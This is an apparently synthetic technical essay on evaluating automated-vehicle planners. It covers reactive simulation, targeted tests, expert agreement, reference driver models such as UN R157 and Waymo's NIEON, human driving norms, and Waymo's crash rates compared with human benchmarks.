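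### Letting other road users react

The simplest closed-loop test replays recorded traffic around the car. If the car waits behind a cyclist for longer than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, a collision that a real driver would probably avoid. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports that replay produces many collisions once the car departs from the recording. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still uses replay for its tests, because reacting traffic makes it hard to separate the car's performance from errors in the traffic model. This is a good reason to use replay for comparing prediction software, but a weaker one for testing a rule about risk, because the risk depends on how other people respond.

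Simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle being tested can also give misleading results. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, re-tested 14 planners and baselines on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They replaced its rule-based traffic, in which each vehicle follows the one ahead, with traffic controlled by a neural network trained on recordings. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

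| What drives the car | Open-loop match with the recording | Replayed traffic | Rule-based reacting traffic | Learned reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 42 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 51 | 43 |

Urban Driver would rank far above PDM-Closed in an open-loop test but below it in every closed-loop test. Even the human driver's score falls, because a replayed recording cannot respond when the surrounding traffic changes.

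Nearly all the planners scored lower with the learned traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that the rule-based vehicles leave large gaps and yield early, which aggressive planners can exploit. A planner that shifts danger onto other drivers will therefore look harmless if those drivers always get out of the way. But the rule-based vehicles also do not detect cars in the next lane, so some planners did better with the learned traffic when changing lanes.

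Neither kind of traffic helps much with the cyclist example. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced nuPlan, the benchmark's simulated pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because real ones are often uncooperative and hard to model. A simulated cyclist therefore keeps riding straight during a pass that might make a real one swerve. Until better models exist, an evaluator could script the cyclist to swerve in a share of the runs and report how the results change with that share.

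People can also drive in the simulation. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) connects a steering wheel and pedals to CommonRoad, so a person can drive among automated cars and the software can save the encounter as a new scenario. This adds reactions that a traffic model might not produce, although people may drive more boldly than usual when they can't get hurt.

Even when the simulated traffic reacts to the car, the score can still depend on the recorded drive. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* points out that some measures reward a planner for staying close to the recorded human's path. These measures penalise a car for giving a cyclist more room than the human did, even if it drives well.

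### Three targeted tests

A feature-swap test checks whether a protected personal feature affects the car's choice. The evaluator runs a scene twice, changing the pedestrian from a man to a woman but keeping their movements identical. The car's trajectory should be the same both times. Some software gives slightly different results in identical runs, so the evaluator should first run the unchanged scene repeatedly to measure that variation.

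Age is harder to test because it may legitimately affect how the car predicts people's movements. The evaluator can feed the planner identical movement predictions for a child and an adult, and check that it returns the same trajectory. A second test with the complete software may show extra caution around the child. That is acceptable in ordinary driving, but in scenes where danger to someone's life is unavoidable, any difference between the child and adult results needs an explanation.

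The simulator limits what a swap can reveal. Many simulators, including nuPlan's, give the planner a list of road users and their positions without generating camera images, so they cannot show whether a car's cameras detect people with darker skin later than others. That test needs a simulator that generates camera images, such as CARLA.

A sensitivity test varies the weights and harm estimates to see when the decision changes. In the cyclist example, suppose the medical evidence puts the severity of a collision for the cyclist anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The worst-off principle selects the middle of the three passes across that whole range, while a rule that minimises total risk switches from the close pass to the wide one at about 0.76. The two totals are nearly equal at that point, so the switch barely changes the planner's score, but it reduces the cyclist's own risk from about 18 to 1.5.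 The evaluator should therefore report how each person's risk changes when the decision does.

To test how the car behaves under uncertainty, the evaluator can switch off the lidar as the car approaches the cyclist, or block the lidar's view with a parked van. With less information, the car should slow down or leave more room. It would be dangerous for the car to continue at the same speed because the cyclist has disappeared from its list of objects. In a simulator without camera images, the evaluator can approximate the test by deleting the cyclist from the list for a second or making her position less certain.

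### Scoring a trajectory by people's reasons

Risk measures leave out some of what people care about, such as the law or how it feels to have a car close behind. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score a trajectory by how well it answers the reasons of different people. They start from the principle of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. When each person has one reason, the score of trajectory $T$ is

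$$S(T)=B(\mathbf w)\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i(T)$$

Here $F_i(T)$ is how well the trajectory satisfies person $i$'s reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over its duration. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The balance function $B$ penalises unequal weights:

$$B(\mathbf w)=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i(w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

where $w_i^*$ is the ideal weight, normally $1/n$. $B$ is 1 when the weights are ideal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

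In the worked example, a car follows a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. Overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants safety and comfort. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, passing with a small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest.

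That result probably depends heavily on the formulas chosen for $F_i$, which penalise following much more than a close pass. The cyclist's momentary score falls to 0.82 if a car comes one metre closer than her safety threshold, but to 0.14 if it follows her for ten seconds longer than she tolerates. Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which cyclists changed their behaviour when a vehicle followed them for a long time, so the discomfort is real. But none of the formulas includes the probability or severity of a collision, so the highest score is not evidence that the small gap is safe.

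The balance function does not protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change which one ranks highest. If her weight is 0.01, all the scores are low, but the other people's reasons still determine the ranking. The paper also gives $B$ as 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the published formula gives 0.40. The 0.487 comes from leaving out the denominator.

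Suryana and colleagues say that their framework does not endorse breaking the law or determine the right weights. They found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the preferred trajectory. They suggest that regulators could use the method during approval without seeing a company's source code. The separate scores would be more useful to regulators than the total, because an official could see when overtaking satisfies the driver at the cyclist's expense. The official would still need a collision measure, and evidence from cyclists that the formula represents their reasons correctly.

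### Asking a panel of experts

An evaluator can also show simulated passes to experts and ask which are acceptable. The usual way to report the result is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most cases are easy. Suppose two experts judge 100 passes. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. They agree on 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

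$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92. Each expert accepts 94% of the passes, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.94^2+0.06^2\approx0.887$. Kappa is then only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts agree about the easy passes, but of the 10 passes that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only 2.

A low kappa may mean that one expert misjudged the gap, or that the experts hold different views about how much delay justifies a closer pass. Showing each expert some clips twice helps distinguish these causes, because an expert who contradicts herself is probably unsure about the case. Asking for the smallest acceptable gap gives more information than asking for a yes or no. The experts should answer separately before they discuss anything, and the evaluator should report any disagreement that remains.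 High agreement does not prove that the experts are right, since engineers with similar training may share a blind spot.

### Examining failures and keeping a record

When the car fails a scene, the evaluator can rerun it with one part of the software replaced. For example, if the car passes too close to a cyclist, the evaluator can give the planner the cyclist's true position and movements. If the car then leaves enough room, the fault lies in perception or prediction. If it still passes too close, the fault may lie in the weights, the limits or the control software.

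After a rule is repaired, the evaluator has to run every scene again, because a change that helps with cyclists may make the car worse at junctions. The evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same scenes and list those where the new version did worse, even if the average improved. Scenes that the car failed in the past stay in the test set.

With repeated testing, developers gradually adjust the software to the scenes they know. In the 2023 competition, Kochdumper and colleagues used 230 scenes that the teams had never seen. Frenetix solved 130 of them (57%), compared with 88% in its separate test on CommonRoad scenes. Tuning may explain part of the gap, but all the competition scenes also had reacting traffic, and the planner had only six hours to finish. An independent body could keep a hidden set of scenes and replace them once developers have seen them.

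Using one planner's scores to choose hard scenes also distorts comparisons. Hagedorn and colleagues used a hard set made up of the scenes on which PDM-Closed had scored worst. With learned traffic, a planner called CaRL beat PDM-Closed by 8 points on that set but by only 1 on the general set. Some of the larger lead may reflect how the scenes were chosen.

A safety case uses these results to argue that the vehicle is safe enough. To support the claim that the car hits no more than two cyclists per million passes, it would record the software version, the scenes and their assumed frequencies, the number of passes, and every collision. It would also explain why the simulated cyclists are realistic enough, list the remaining failures, and name the person who accepted them. It should include negative results too, such as a sensitivity test in which a plausible harm estimate changed the car's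 choice.

The assumptions behind a simulation need as much attention as its results. If the safety case assumes that 1% of cyclists swerve during a pass and later observations suggest 3%, the simulation results no longer support the collision claim, even if the software is unchanged. The developer then has to rerun the tests with the new figure.

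## Comparing a learned policy with human driving norms

A learned policy can drive just like the people in its training data and still break the law or endanger pedestrians. To test whether a policy "drives like a human", an evaluator must specify which human and which kind of norm. The norm could be what most drivers do, what road users expect of each other, what the law requires, or what a careful driver would do. These often coincide, but they differ in ordinary situations like those in the table, which are illustrations, not measurements.

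| Situation | Common habit | What others expect | What the law typically requires | What a careful driver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h street lined with parked vans | Drives at 55 to 60 | Keeps up with traffic | At most 50 | Slows to 35 or 40 because the vans may hide someone |
| Stop sign at an empty junction | Rolls through at walking pace | Pauses briefly | Stops completely | Stops where both directions are visible |
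| Merging onto a busy road | Takes the first gap that fits | Signals, and the next driver makes room | Gives way to traffic already on the road | Matches its speed and waits for a gap that forces nobody to brake |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Drives on if she hesitates | Slows early if it intends to stop | Gives way | Slows before she has to guess |

Each habit is more common on some roads than on others, so an evaluator has to count it where the car will drive. Expectations are harder to measure because a recording doesn't show them directly. If a car stops fully at a stop sign and the driver behind it brakes hard, the braking suggests that the driver expected the car to roll through. The survey by Baby and colleagues suggests that people also treat these situations differently. Respondents put safety first in every scenario, but the researchers classified scenarios in which the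 car yields as moral and those in which paths cross as legal.

An automated car must account for human drivers' bad habits even if it should not copy them. Suppose it is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car 80 metres away on a 50 km/h road, and the turn takes five seconds. At the speed limit, the oncoming car arrives after 5.8 seconds. At 65 km/h, it arrives after 4.4 seconds and hits the turning car. Recordings of speeding drivers should therefore inform the automated car's predictions of other traffic, but they are a poor basis for choosing its own speed.

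### Reference drivers

A reference driver gives the evaluator a specific standard of human driving to compare the car with. The table summarises five candidates, which differ most in how they treat reaction time.

| Reference driver | Main assumption | When it responds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver in crash data | Includes drunk, tired and distracted people | No response time, only a crash rate | Cannot drive in a simulated scene |
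| First UN model | Ignores another car's drift of up to 0.375 m from its lane centre | 1.15 s after the other car drifts further, once a collision is less than 2 s away | Brakes at 7.6 m/s² |
| Second UN model | Anticipates danger from predicted paths | When the paths suggest a risk, and more strongly as the risk grows | Brakes at up to 4 m/s², or 6 if a crash is imminent |
| Waymo's NIEON model | Is never impaired and always watches the conflict | After a time that depends on how the surprise unfolds | Brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and can swerve |
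| Active-inference model | Has limited perception and expects others to follow the rules | When enough surprise has accumulated | Brakes, steers or accelerates, and can change its plan |

The average driver is a weak standard because a car could beat it just by never being drunk. But it is difficult to remove the bad driving from the average. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a 2021 proposal by Goodall to estimate the crash rate of drivers who take no such risks. The study points out that people who stop using their phones may do something else that distracts them. In one analysis, drivers who were not on the phone were more likely to do so, and the crash rate fell less than expected as a result.

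The two UN models come from Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the models separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. Regulators expect the car to avoid the preventable ones. The models cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

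The first model's fixed delay is a problem when another vehicle cuts in quickly. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. When it has drifted 0.375 metres, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking, and the model's 1.15-second delay begins. If the car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 0.1 metres over the marking when the model can first brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over.

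In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a vehicle cut in. The recordings came from a US study that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers removed each driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and let a model take over. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

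The first model braked in 34 events, a median of half a second later than the human driver, and crashed in three. All three crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways quickly. A regulator relying on this model would classify those crashes as unpreventable, although human drivers had prevented them. The second model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than human drivers did, and more than two seconds earlier in five events. It once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

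The evidence against the first model is stronger than the evidence against the second. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. A careful driver should therefore have responded at least as early as these drivers did, so braking earlier than they did does not by itself show that the second model is too cautious. Its braking for a vehicle two lanes away is better evidence of excessive caution, as is an earlier study in which it often braked for vehicles that never left their lane.

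A reference model can also be too cautious. If it brakes when another vehicle wobbles harmlessly, and that vehicle then happens to cut in, the model avoids a crash that even a careful person might not have avoided. The regulator would then hold the car to a standard that no human meets. That may be desirable, but the regulator should choose it openly and not describe it as human performance.

New UN rules adopted in June 2026 apply the same general standard to automated driving beyond motorways. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The two models can only brake and cover only three motorway situations, so they cannot be used to determine what that standard requires at a pedestrian crossing.

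Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It has no fixed reaction time because, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure one. If a car ahead slows gently and then brakes hard, a driver could be responding to either change. Waymo's researchers therefore mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete, and estimate the response time from the time between the two. They fitted this estimate to human crashes and near-crashes.

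Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON, Waymo's own model of an attentive driver, in simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts that required urgent action, the software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Relative to the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. These results come from a small set of cases and do not show how closely NIEON resembles an attentive person.

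NIEON simulates braking alone, braking with a swerve to the left, and braking with a swerve to the right, and is scored on whichever turns out best (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). This makes it a strict benchmark in one respect, because a person has to choose without knowing the result.

In another respect, NIEON is lenient, because it starts each conflict at the tested car's speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 19 metres ahead. A driver who responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops just in time from 50 km/h, but from 60 km/h hits her at about 37 km/h. If the tested car approaches at 60 km/h, NIEON does too, so the comparison does not count the speeding against the car. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model evaluates only collision avoidance, so an evaluator needs a separate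 test of how the car behaves before a conflict begins.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, model how people actually respond, including when they fail. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe. The simulated driver keeps predicting what will happen under its current plan. Surprise builds up as a collision looks more likely, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. In one simulation, a car ahead braked suddenly from 54 km/h. The driver took 1.4 seconds to respond, including 0.6 to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals.

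The researchers tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that strays across the road. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a vehicle turned right on a red light into the driver's path. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian driving simulator. It also crashed in many of the same situations as people did. When an oncoming car headed straight for them, most people in a British simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs.

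Part of the reason is that the model, like people, assumes others will obey the rules. When the researchers removed this assumption, the model avoided nearly every collision at the junction but became unrealistically cautious in uneventful traffic. This helps explain why competent drivers sometimes respond late, but it does not make those crashes acceptable for an automated car that can respond faster. The model is better suited to simulating the people around the car than to setting the standard the car must meet. Even for simulation it needs more work, because the tests included only one other vehicle, which did not react to it, and the researchers wrote the relevant norms separately for each situation.

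The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* draws a similar distinction between models used to imitate traffic, which should reproduce real behaviour accurately, and models used to set safety requirements, which should perceive risk in time. An evaluator who uses one model for both purposes has to choose between reproducing drivers' mistakes realistically and setting a good safety standard.

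### Why agreement with recordings is weak evidence

Developers can avoid choosing a reference driver by measuring how often the policy does what the recorded driver did, but this agreement rate can be high even if the policy often fails in rare, important situations. In an invented set of 10,000 approaches to a crossing, a pedestrian steps out in 50, and the recorded driver yields each time. The policy wrongly fails to yield in 20 of those 50 and matches the driver everywhere else. It agrees with the driver in 99.8% of approaches but fails in 40% of those where it needed to yield. A policy that never yielded but matched the driver in the other 9,950 approaches would still score 99.5%.

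Correcting for chance does not solve the problem, because Cohen's kappa, introduced in the previous section, is still about 0.75 here, which many analysts would consider good. The evaluator therefore needs to report the missed yields separately, as a share of the approaches in which the car should have yielded. Fifty such approaches are too few for a precise estimate, since 20 failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 26% to 55%.

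Average distance from the recorded path has the same weakness. A policy with an average error of 10 centimetres may be 10 centimetres off all the time, or it may be 1 centimetre off 99% of the time and 9 metres off the rest, which could put it in the opposite lane.

Comparing whole distributions is somewhat better. An evaluator can plot all the gaps that people leave when passing cyclists beside those the policy leaves, and compare the smallest ones. But if people pass too close in 5% of cases, a policy that does the same will still match them. All these measures use the recorded driver as the standard, so a policy scores well for copying a driver who failed to yield.

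Open-loop tests can also hide errors that build up over time, because they put the policy back in the recorded situation at every step. Suppose a policy steers 0.2 degrees too far towards the kerb at 50 km/h. In an open-loop test, the error stays at 0.2 degrees, which looks negligible. In a closed-loop test, the car moves about 5 centimetres closer to the kerb each second and, unless the policy corrects itself, is nearly half a metre off course after ten seconds. By then the car may also be in a position that never occurred in the policy's training data.

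A policy can also score well by repeating what the driver was just doing. In a 30-second approach recorded ten times a second, a driver might begin braking once and keep braking until the car stops. A policy that copies the action from a tenth of a second earlier is wrong in only one of about 300 frames. When the policy controls the car, however, it copies its own previous action, so it never starts to brake.

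*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test in which researchers trained a published driver model separately on each of 3,279 human lane changes, then put it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. Unfamiliar traffic cannot explain these failures, because each test used the same lane change the model had been trained on.

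The disagreement persists in newer work, including the nuPlan tests in the previous section, where a learned planner beat one with hand-written rules only in the open-loop test. The crossing game of Yang and colleagues shows a subtler difference. They first tested language models open-loop, at 6,924 moments from recorded games in which the other player's movements were fixed. A prompt that prioritized avoiding collisions made the models much less likely than people to cross first, and the researchers judged them overly cautious. But when a small policy based on that prompt played live, it and its human partner together scored roughly 28% more than two people did, judging by the reported comparisons. Unlike a recorded partner, a live one can respond to a cautious car by going first. The two tests used different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the open-loop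 test did not capture much of the benefit of yielding.

### Regional habits and norms that change

A policy that suits one city may confuse people in another. According to TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a flyer from a Dutch research institute, people expect fairness, politeness and short travel times from drivers, among other things, and the importance of these expectations varies with the local population. Traffic laws also differ. In the US and Canada, drivers may generally turn right on red if they yield, so drivers with a green light learn to expect vehicles to edge towards the junction. A model trained there might not respond cautiously enough to the same movement in a country where turning right on red is illegal.

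Test results for reference driver models may also depend on where the data were recorded. Olleja and colleagues tested models from a regulation that applies in Europe on American near-crashes, and they note that the US has a higher crash rate and different roads. Their results are still relevant to Europe because a quick cut-in is dangerous anywhere, but a European regulator would want to repeat the test with local recordings.

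It helps to separate the conventions in human driving from the risks. Flashing the headlights means "go ahead" in some places and "get out of my way" in others, and a car should follow the local convention because people will otherwise misread it. Drivers who fail to yield at crossings put pedestrians at risk, and a car has no reason to copy them, however common this is. Where yielding is rare, it may still have to yield differently, for example by slowing earlier, because the driver behind may not expect it to stop and a driver in the next lane may overtake it without seeing the pedestrian.

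Norms may also change as automated cars become common. If most cars on a street stop fully at every stop sign, human drivers behind them have to stop as well, and rolling through may start to seem rude. Pedestrians might learn that an automated car always yields and then assume the same of a human driver who doesn't. A reference model fitted to earlier traffic would gradually become outdated.

Retraining on newer recordings only partly solves the problem, because those recordings increasingly show people reacting to automated cars. If the cars start out slightly too cautious, people learn to push in front of them, and a policy trained on recordings of this may learn that letting people push in is normal. Developers therefore need to keep the original standard and check each version against it. They also cannot leave the adjustment to the car, because Bennett Jones reports that under the new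 UN rules, automated driving systems may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time.

### People who exploit a cautious car

If everyone knows that a car will always brake, some people will step out in front of it or cut into the gap it leaves. How often this would happen is uncertain, but the resulting delay depends heavily on the situation. The delay is small on a motorway, where a car that keeps a two-second gap loses about two seconds each time someone cuts in and it drops back, so 30 such drivers would delay it by about a minute. At a busy crossing, a steady stream of pedestrians could hold the car up indefinitely.

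One response is to make the car less predictable, so that people can't be sure it will stop. This would work only if the car sometimes endangered someone, who might be a child who knew nothing about the strategy. It would also reduce the predictability that Yang and colleagues found in successful encounters.

A car can be assertive without being dangerous. It can signal early, hold its place in a merging queue, and creep forward slowly enough to stop in time. At 5 km/h, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 60 centimetres. If it keeps more than that distance from the nearest pedestrian, it can signal that it is about to go and still yield if she steps out. Children and people with poor sight may not notice the signal, so the car has to stop for them whether or not they have noticed it.

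Assertiveness also needs a limit that depends on who bears the risk. Edging into a gap between two barely moving cars risks little more than a scratch. Doing the same to a cyclist uses her fear of injury to gain a few seconds, much like the norm in the crossing game that favoured the player with less to lose. If pedestrians block a street for long periods, the city can install a traffic light, which is fairer than making cars more intimidating.

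### Rules that most drivers break

The best argument for letting a car break a widely ignored rule is that obeying it can surprise people. A car doing 100 km/h where everyone else does 110 is constantly overtaken, and a driver who expects a rolling stop may hit a car that stops completely. Supporters can add that police tolerate small violations, so the rule they enforce differs from the written one, and that passengers will not use a car that holds up traffic.

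The size of the danger matters, however. If a car merges at 100 km/h, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 110 km/h, the second car would take nearly 11 seconds to reach it. The merging car can also wait for a larger gap, which takes longer but requires no speeding. At a stop sign, the risk from the driver behind is more immediate, but the car can reduce it by braking earlier.

The case against copying drivers' speeding is stronger in town. In the earlier example, driving 10 km/h faster meant that the car hit the pedestrian at 37 km/h instead of stopping just short of her. Most drivers may accept that risk, but the pedestrian bears it, and the prevalence of speeding does not show that she has agreed to it. A developer who permits 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone also permits it for the whole fleet, which may make the habit harder to change.

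New UN rules also pose a legal obstacle. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, so a company cannot excuse a failure to comply by showing that its vehicle matches a competent human.

On balance, an automated car should not break a rule just because most drivers do. If obeying the rule creates a real danger, as it may when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid someone lying in the road, legislators can write a narrow exception and developers can test it. If a speed limit is dangerously low, the road authority should raise it for everyone. Until then, the car can obey the limit and keep to the slower lane.

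### A validation protocol

An evaluator who wants to compare a learned policy with human norms could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what each norm is for. The law and careful driving set the minimum for the car's own conduct, local expectations guide its timing and signals, and common habits inform its predictions of other people. Write down any authorised exceptions, and fix the software version before testing begins.

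2. Check the reference driver before using it. Run it on local crashes, near-crashes and uneventful driving, and compare its collisions and the timing of its braking with those of real drivers. If two references disagree about whether a crash was preventable, report both results and have experts examine the case.

3. Test the approach separately from the emergency. Measure the car's speed, following distance and behaviour near hidden areas against the standard for careful driving. Then start the car and the reference driver from the same conflict and compare their responses. Repeat the comparison with the reference driver approaching at a careful speed, so that a car cannot benefit from its own speeding.

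4. Collect enough cases of each important kind. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails to yield in fewer than 1% of cases in which a pedestrian steps out, the evaluator needs about 300 representative cases without a single failure. Thousands of approaches to an empty crossing do not count towards that number.

5. Run the tests closed-loop, with people who react, and judge them in two stages, as *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* recommends for driver models. First check whether the car chose an acceptable manoeuvre, such as yielding. Then check whether its timing and safety margins were acceptable. Use open-loop agreement only to find recordings that deserve a closer look.

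6. Set a minimum for each type of conflict and road user. Kusano and colleagues group scenarios in this way so that a good overall result cannot hide poor performance with, for example, cyclists. Waymo requires its car to match or beat NIEON in each group but not in every single variation. An evaluator who adopts this approach should still examine every case in which the car caused a serious injury that the reference driver avoided.

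7. Include people who test the car's patience. Have some simulated pedestrians step out repeatedly and some drivers cut in whenever there is room. Record the delay, any hard braking behind the car, and whether the car becomes less safe towards the next person who steps out.

8. Repeat the relevant tests in each region and keep using the same criteria after release. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, propose a framework that covers both scenario tests and later monitoring, and that judges more than collision avoidance. If people begin to treat the cars differently, update the simulated road users and rerun the tests, but do not lower the standard for yielding just because local drivers yield less often.

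## Checking the rules against what happens on the road

Once automated vehicles are in service, an evaluator can count injuries instead of predicting them. The counts can show whether a fleet hurts fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and which road users benefit. It is harder to infer from them what rule the planner follows. If a fleet rarely hits cyclists, its planner may leave them plenty of room, or the cars may mostly use streets where few people cycle.

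### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the data cover about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024, so Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes. Allowing only for chance variation in that number, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%.

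The result also depends on a judgement about which crashes count. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of 736. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard and got 26.8%, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would give about 79, and a reduction of 61%. However, the human crash rate is probably too low, which would understate the reduction, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, including some that a reasonable person would report.

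The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. Waymo avoids most of the reportability problem by counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

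The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate. The crash numbers in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals come from a simple calculation that uses the counts and treats the benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
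|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The 32% estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but no plausible value would eliminate the reduction. An earlier peer-reviewed company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over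 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

It seems well established that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the same streets. The result does not show how they compare with careful drivers, and we can't extend it to other companies because they publish little or no mileage data.

### Who gains from a lower average

A fall in total injuries can hide a rise for one group. Suppose an automated fleet replaces human drivers in a city and the total distance driven stays the same. Injuries to vehicle occupants fall from 100 a year to 30, while injuries to cyclists rise by 50%, from 10 to 15. Total injuries fall by 59%, from 110 to 45. A utilitarian might accept this result, but a cyclist could reasonably object that the fleet made driving safer partly at her expense, or at least did nothing to protect her.

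The evaluator might not be able to confirm that cyclists are worse off. If their true risk had stayed at 10 injuries a year, chance would still produce 15 or more in about 8% of years. The fall in occupant injuries is far too large to be chance. The benefit to occupants therefore becomes clear years before the harm to cyclists does, and an official who waits for the harm to be statistically significant will approve the fleet in the meantime. With ten times as much driving, a rise from 100 to 150 would be unmistakable.

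Waymo's figures do not show this pattern, since its injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all far below the human benchmark. The smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate. They make up about 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark but 48% of Waymo's.

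Part of the reason is that a car can do more to avoid hitting things than to avoid being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If Waymo's planner shifts risk to the driver behind by braking hard for uncertain detections, the effect isn't large enough to make its cars more likely to be rear-ended than human-driven ones. But a planner that braked more gently might have reduced these crashes further, and crash counts can't show whether it would have.

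The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so an evaluator can't add up the injuries to each group to see how risk is distributed. For example, a crash that bruises a passenger and breaks a cyclist's leg appears as a single serious injury.

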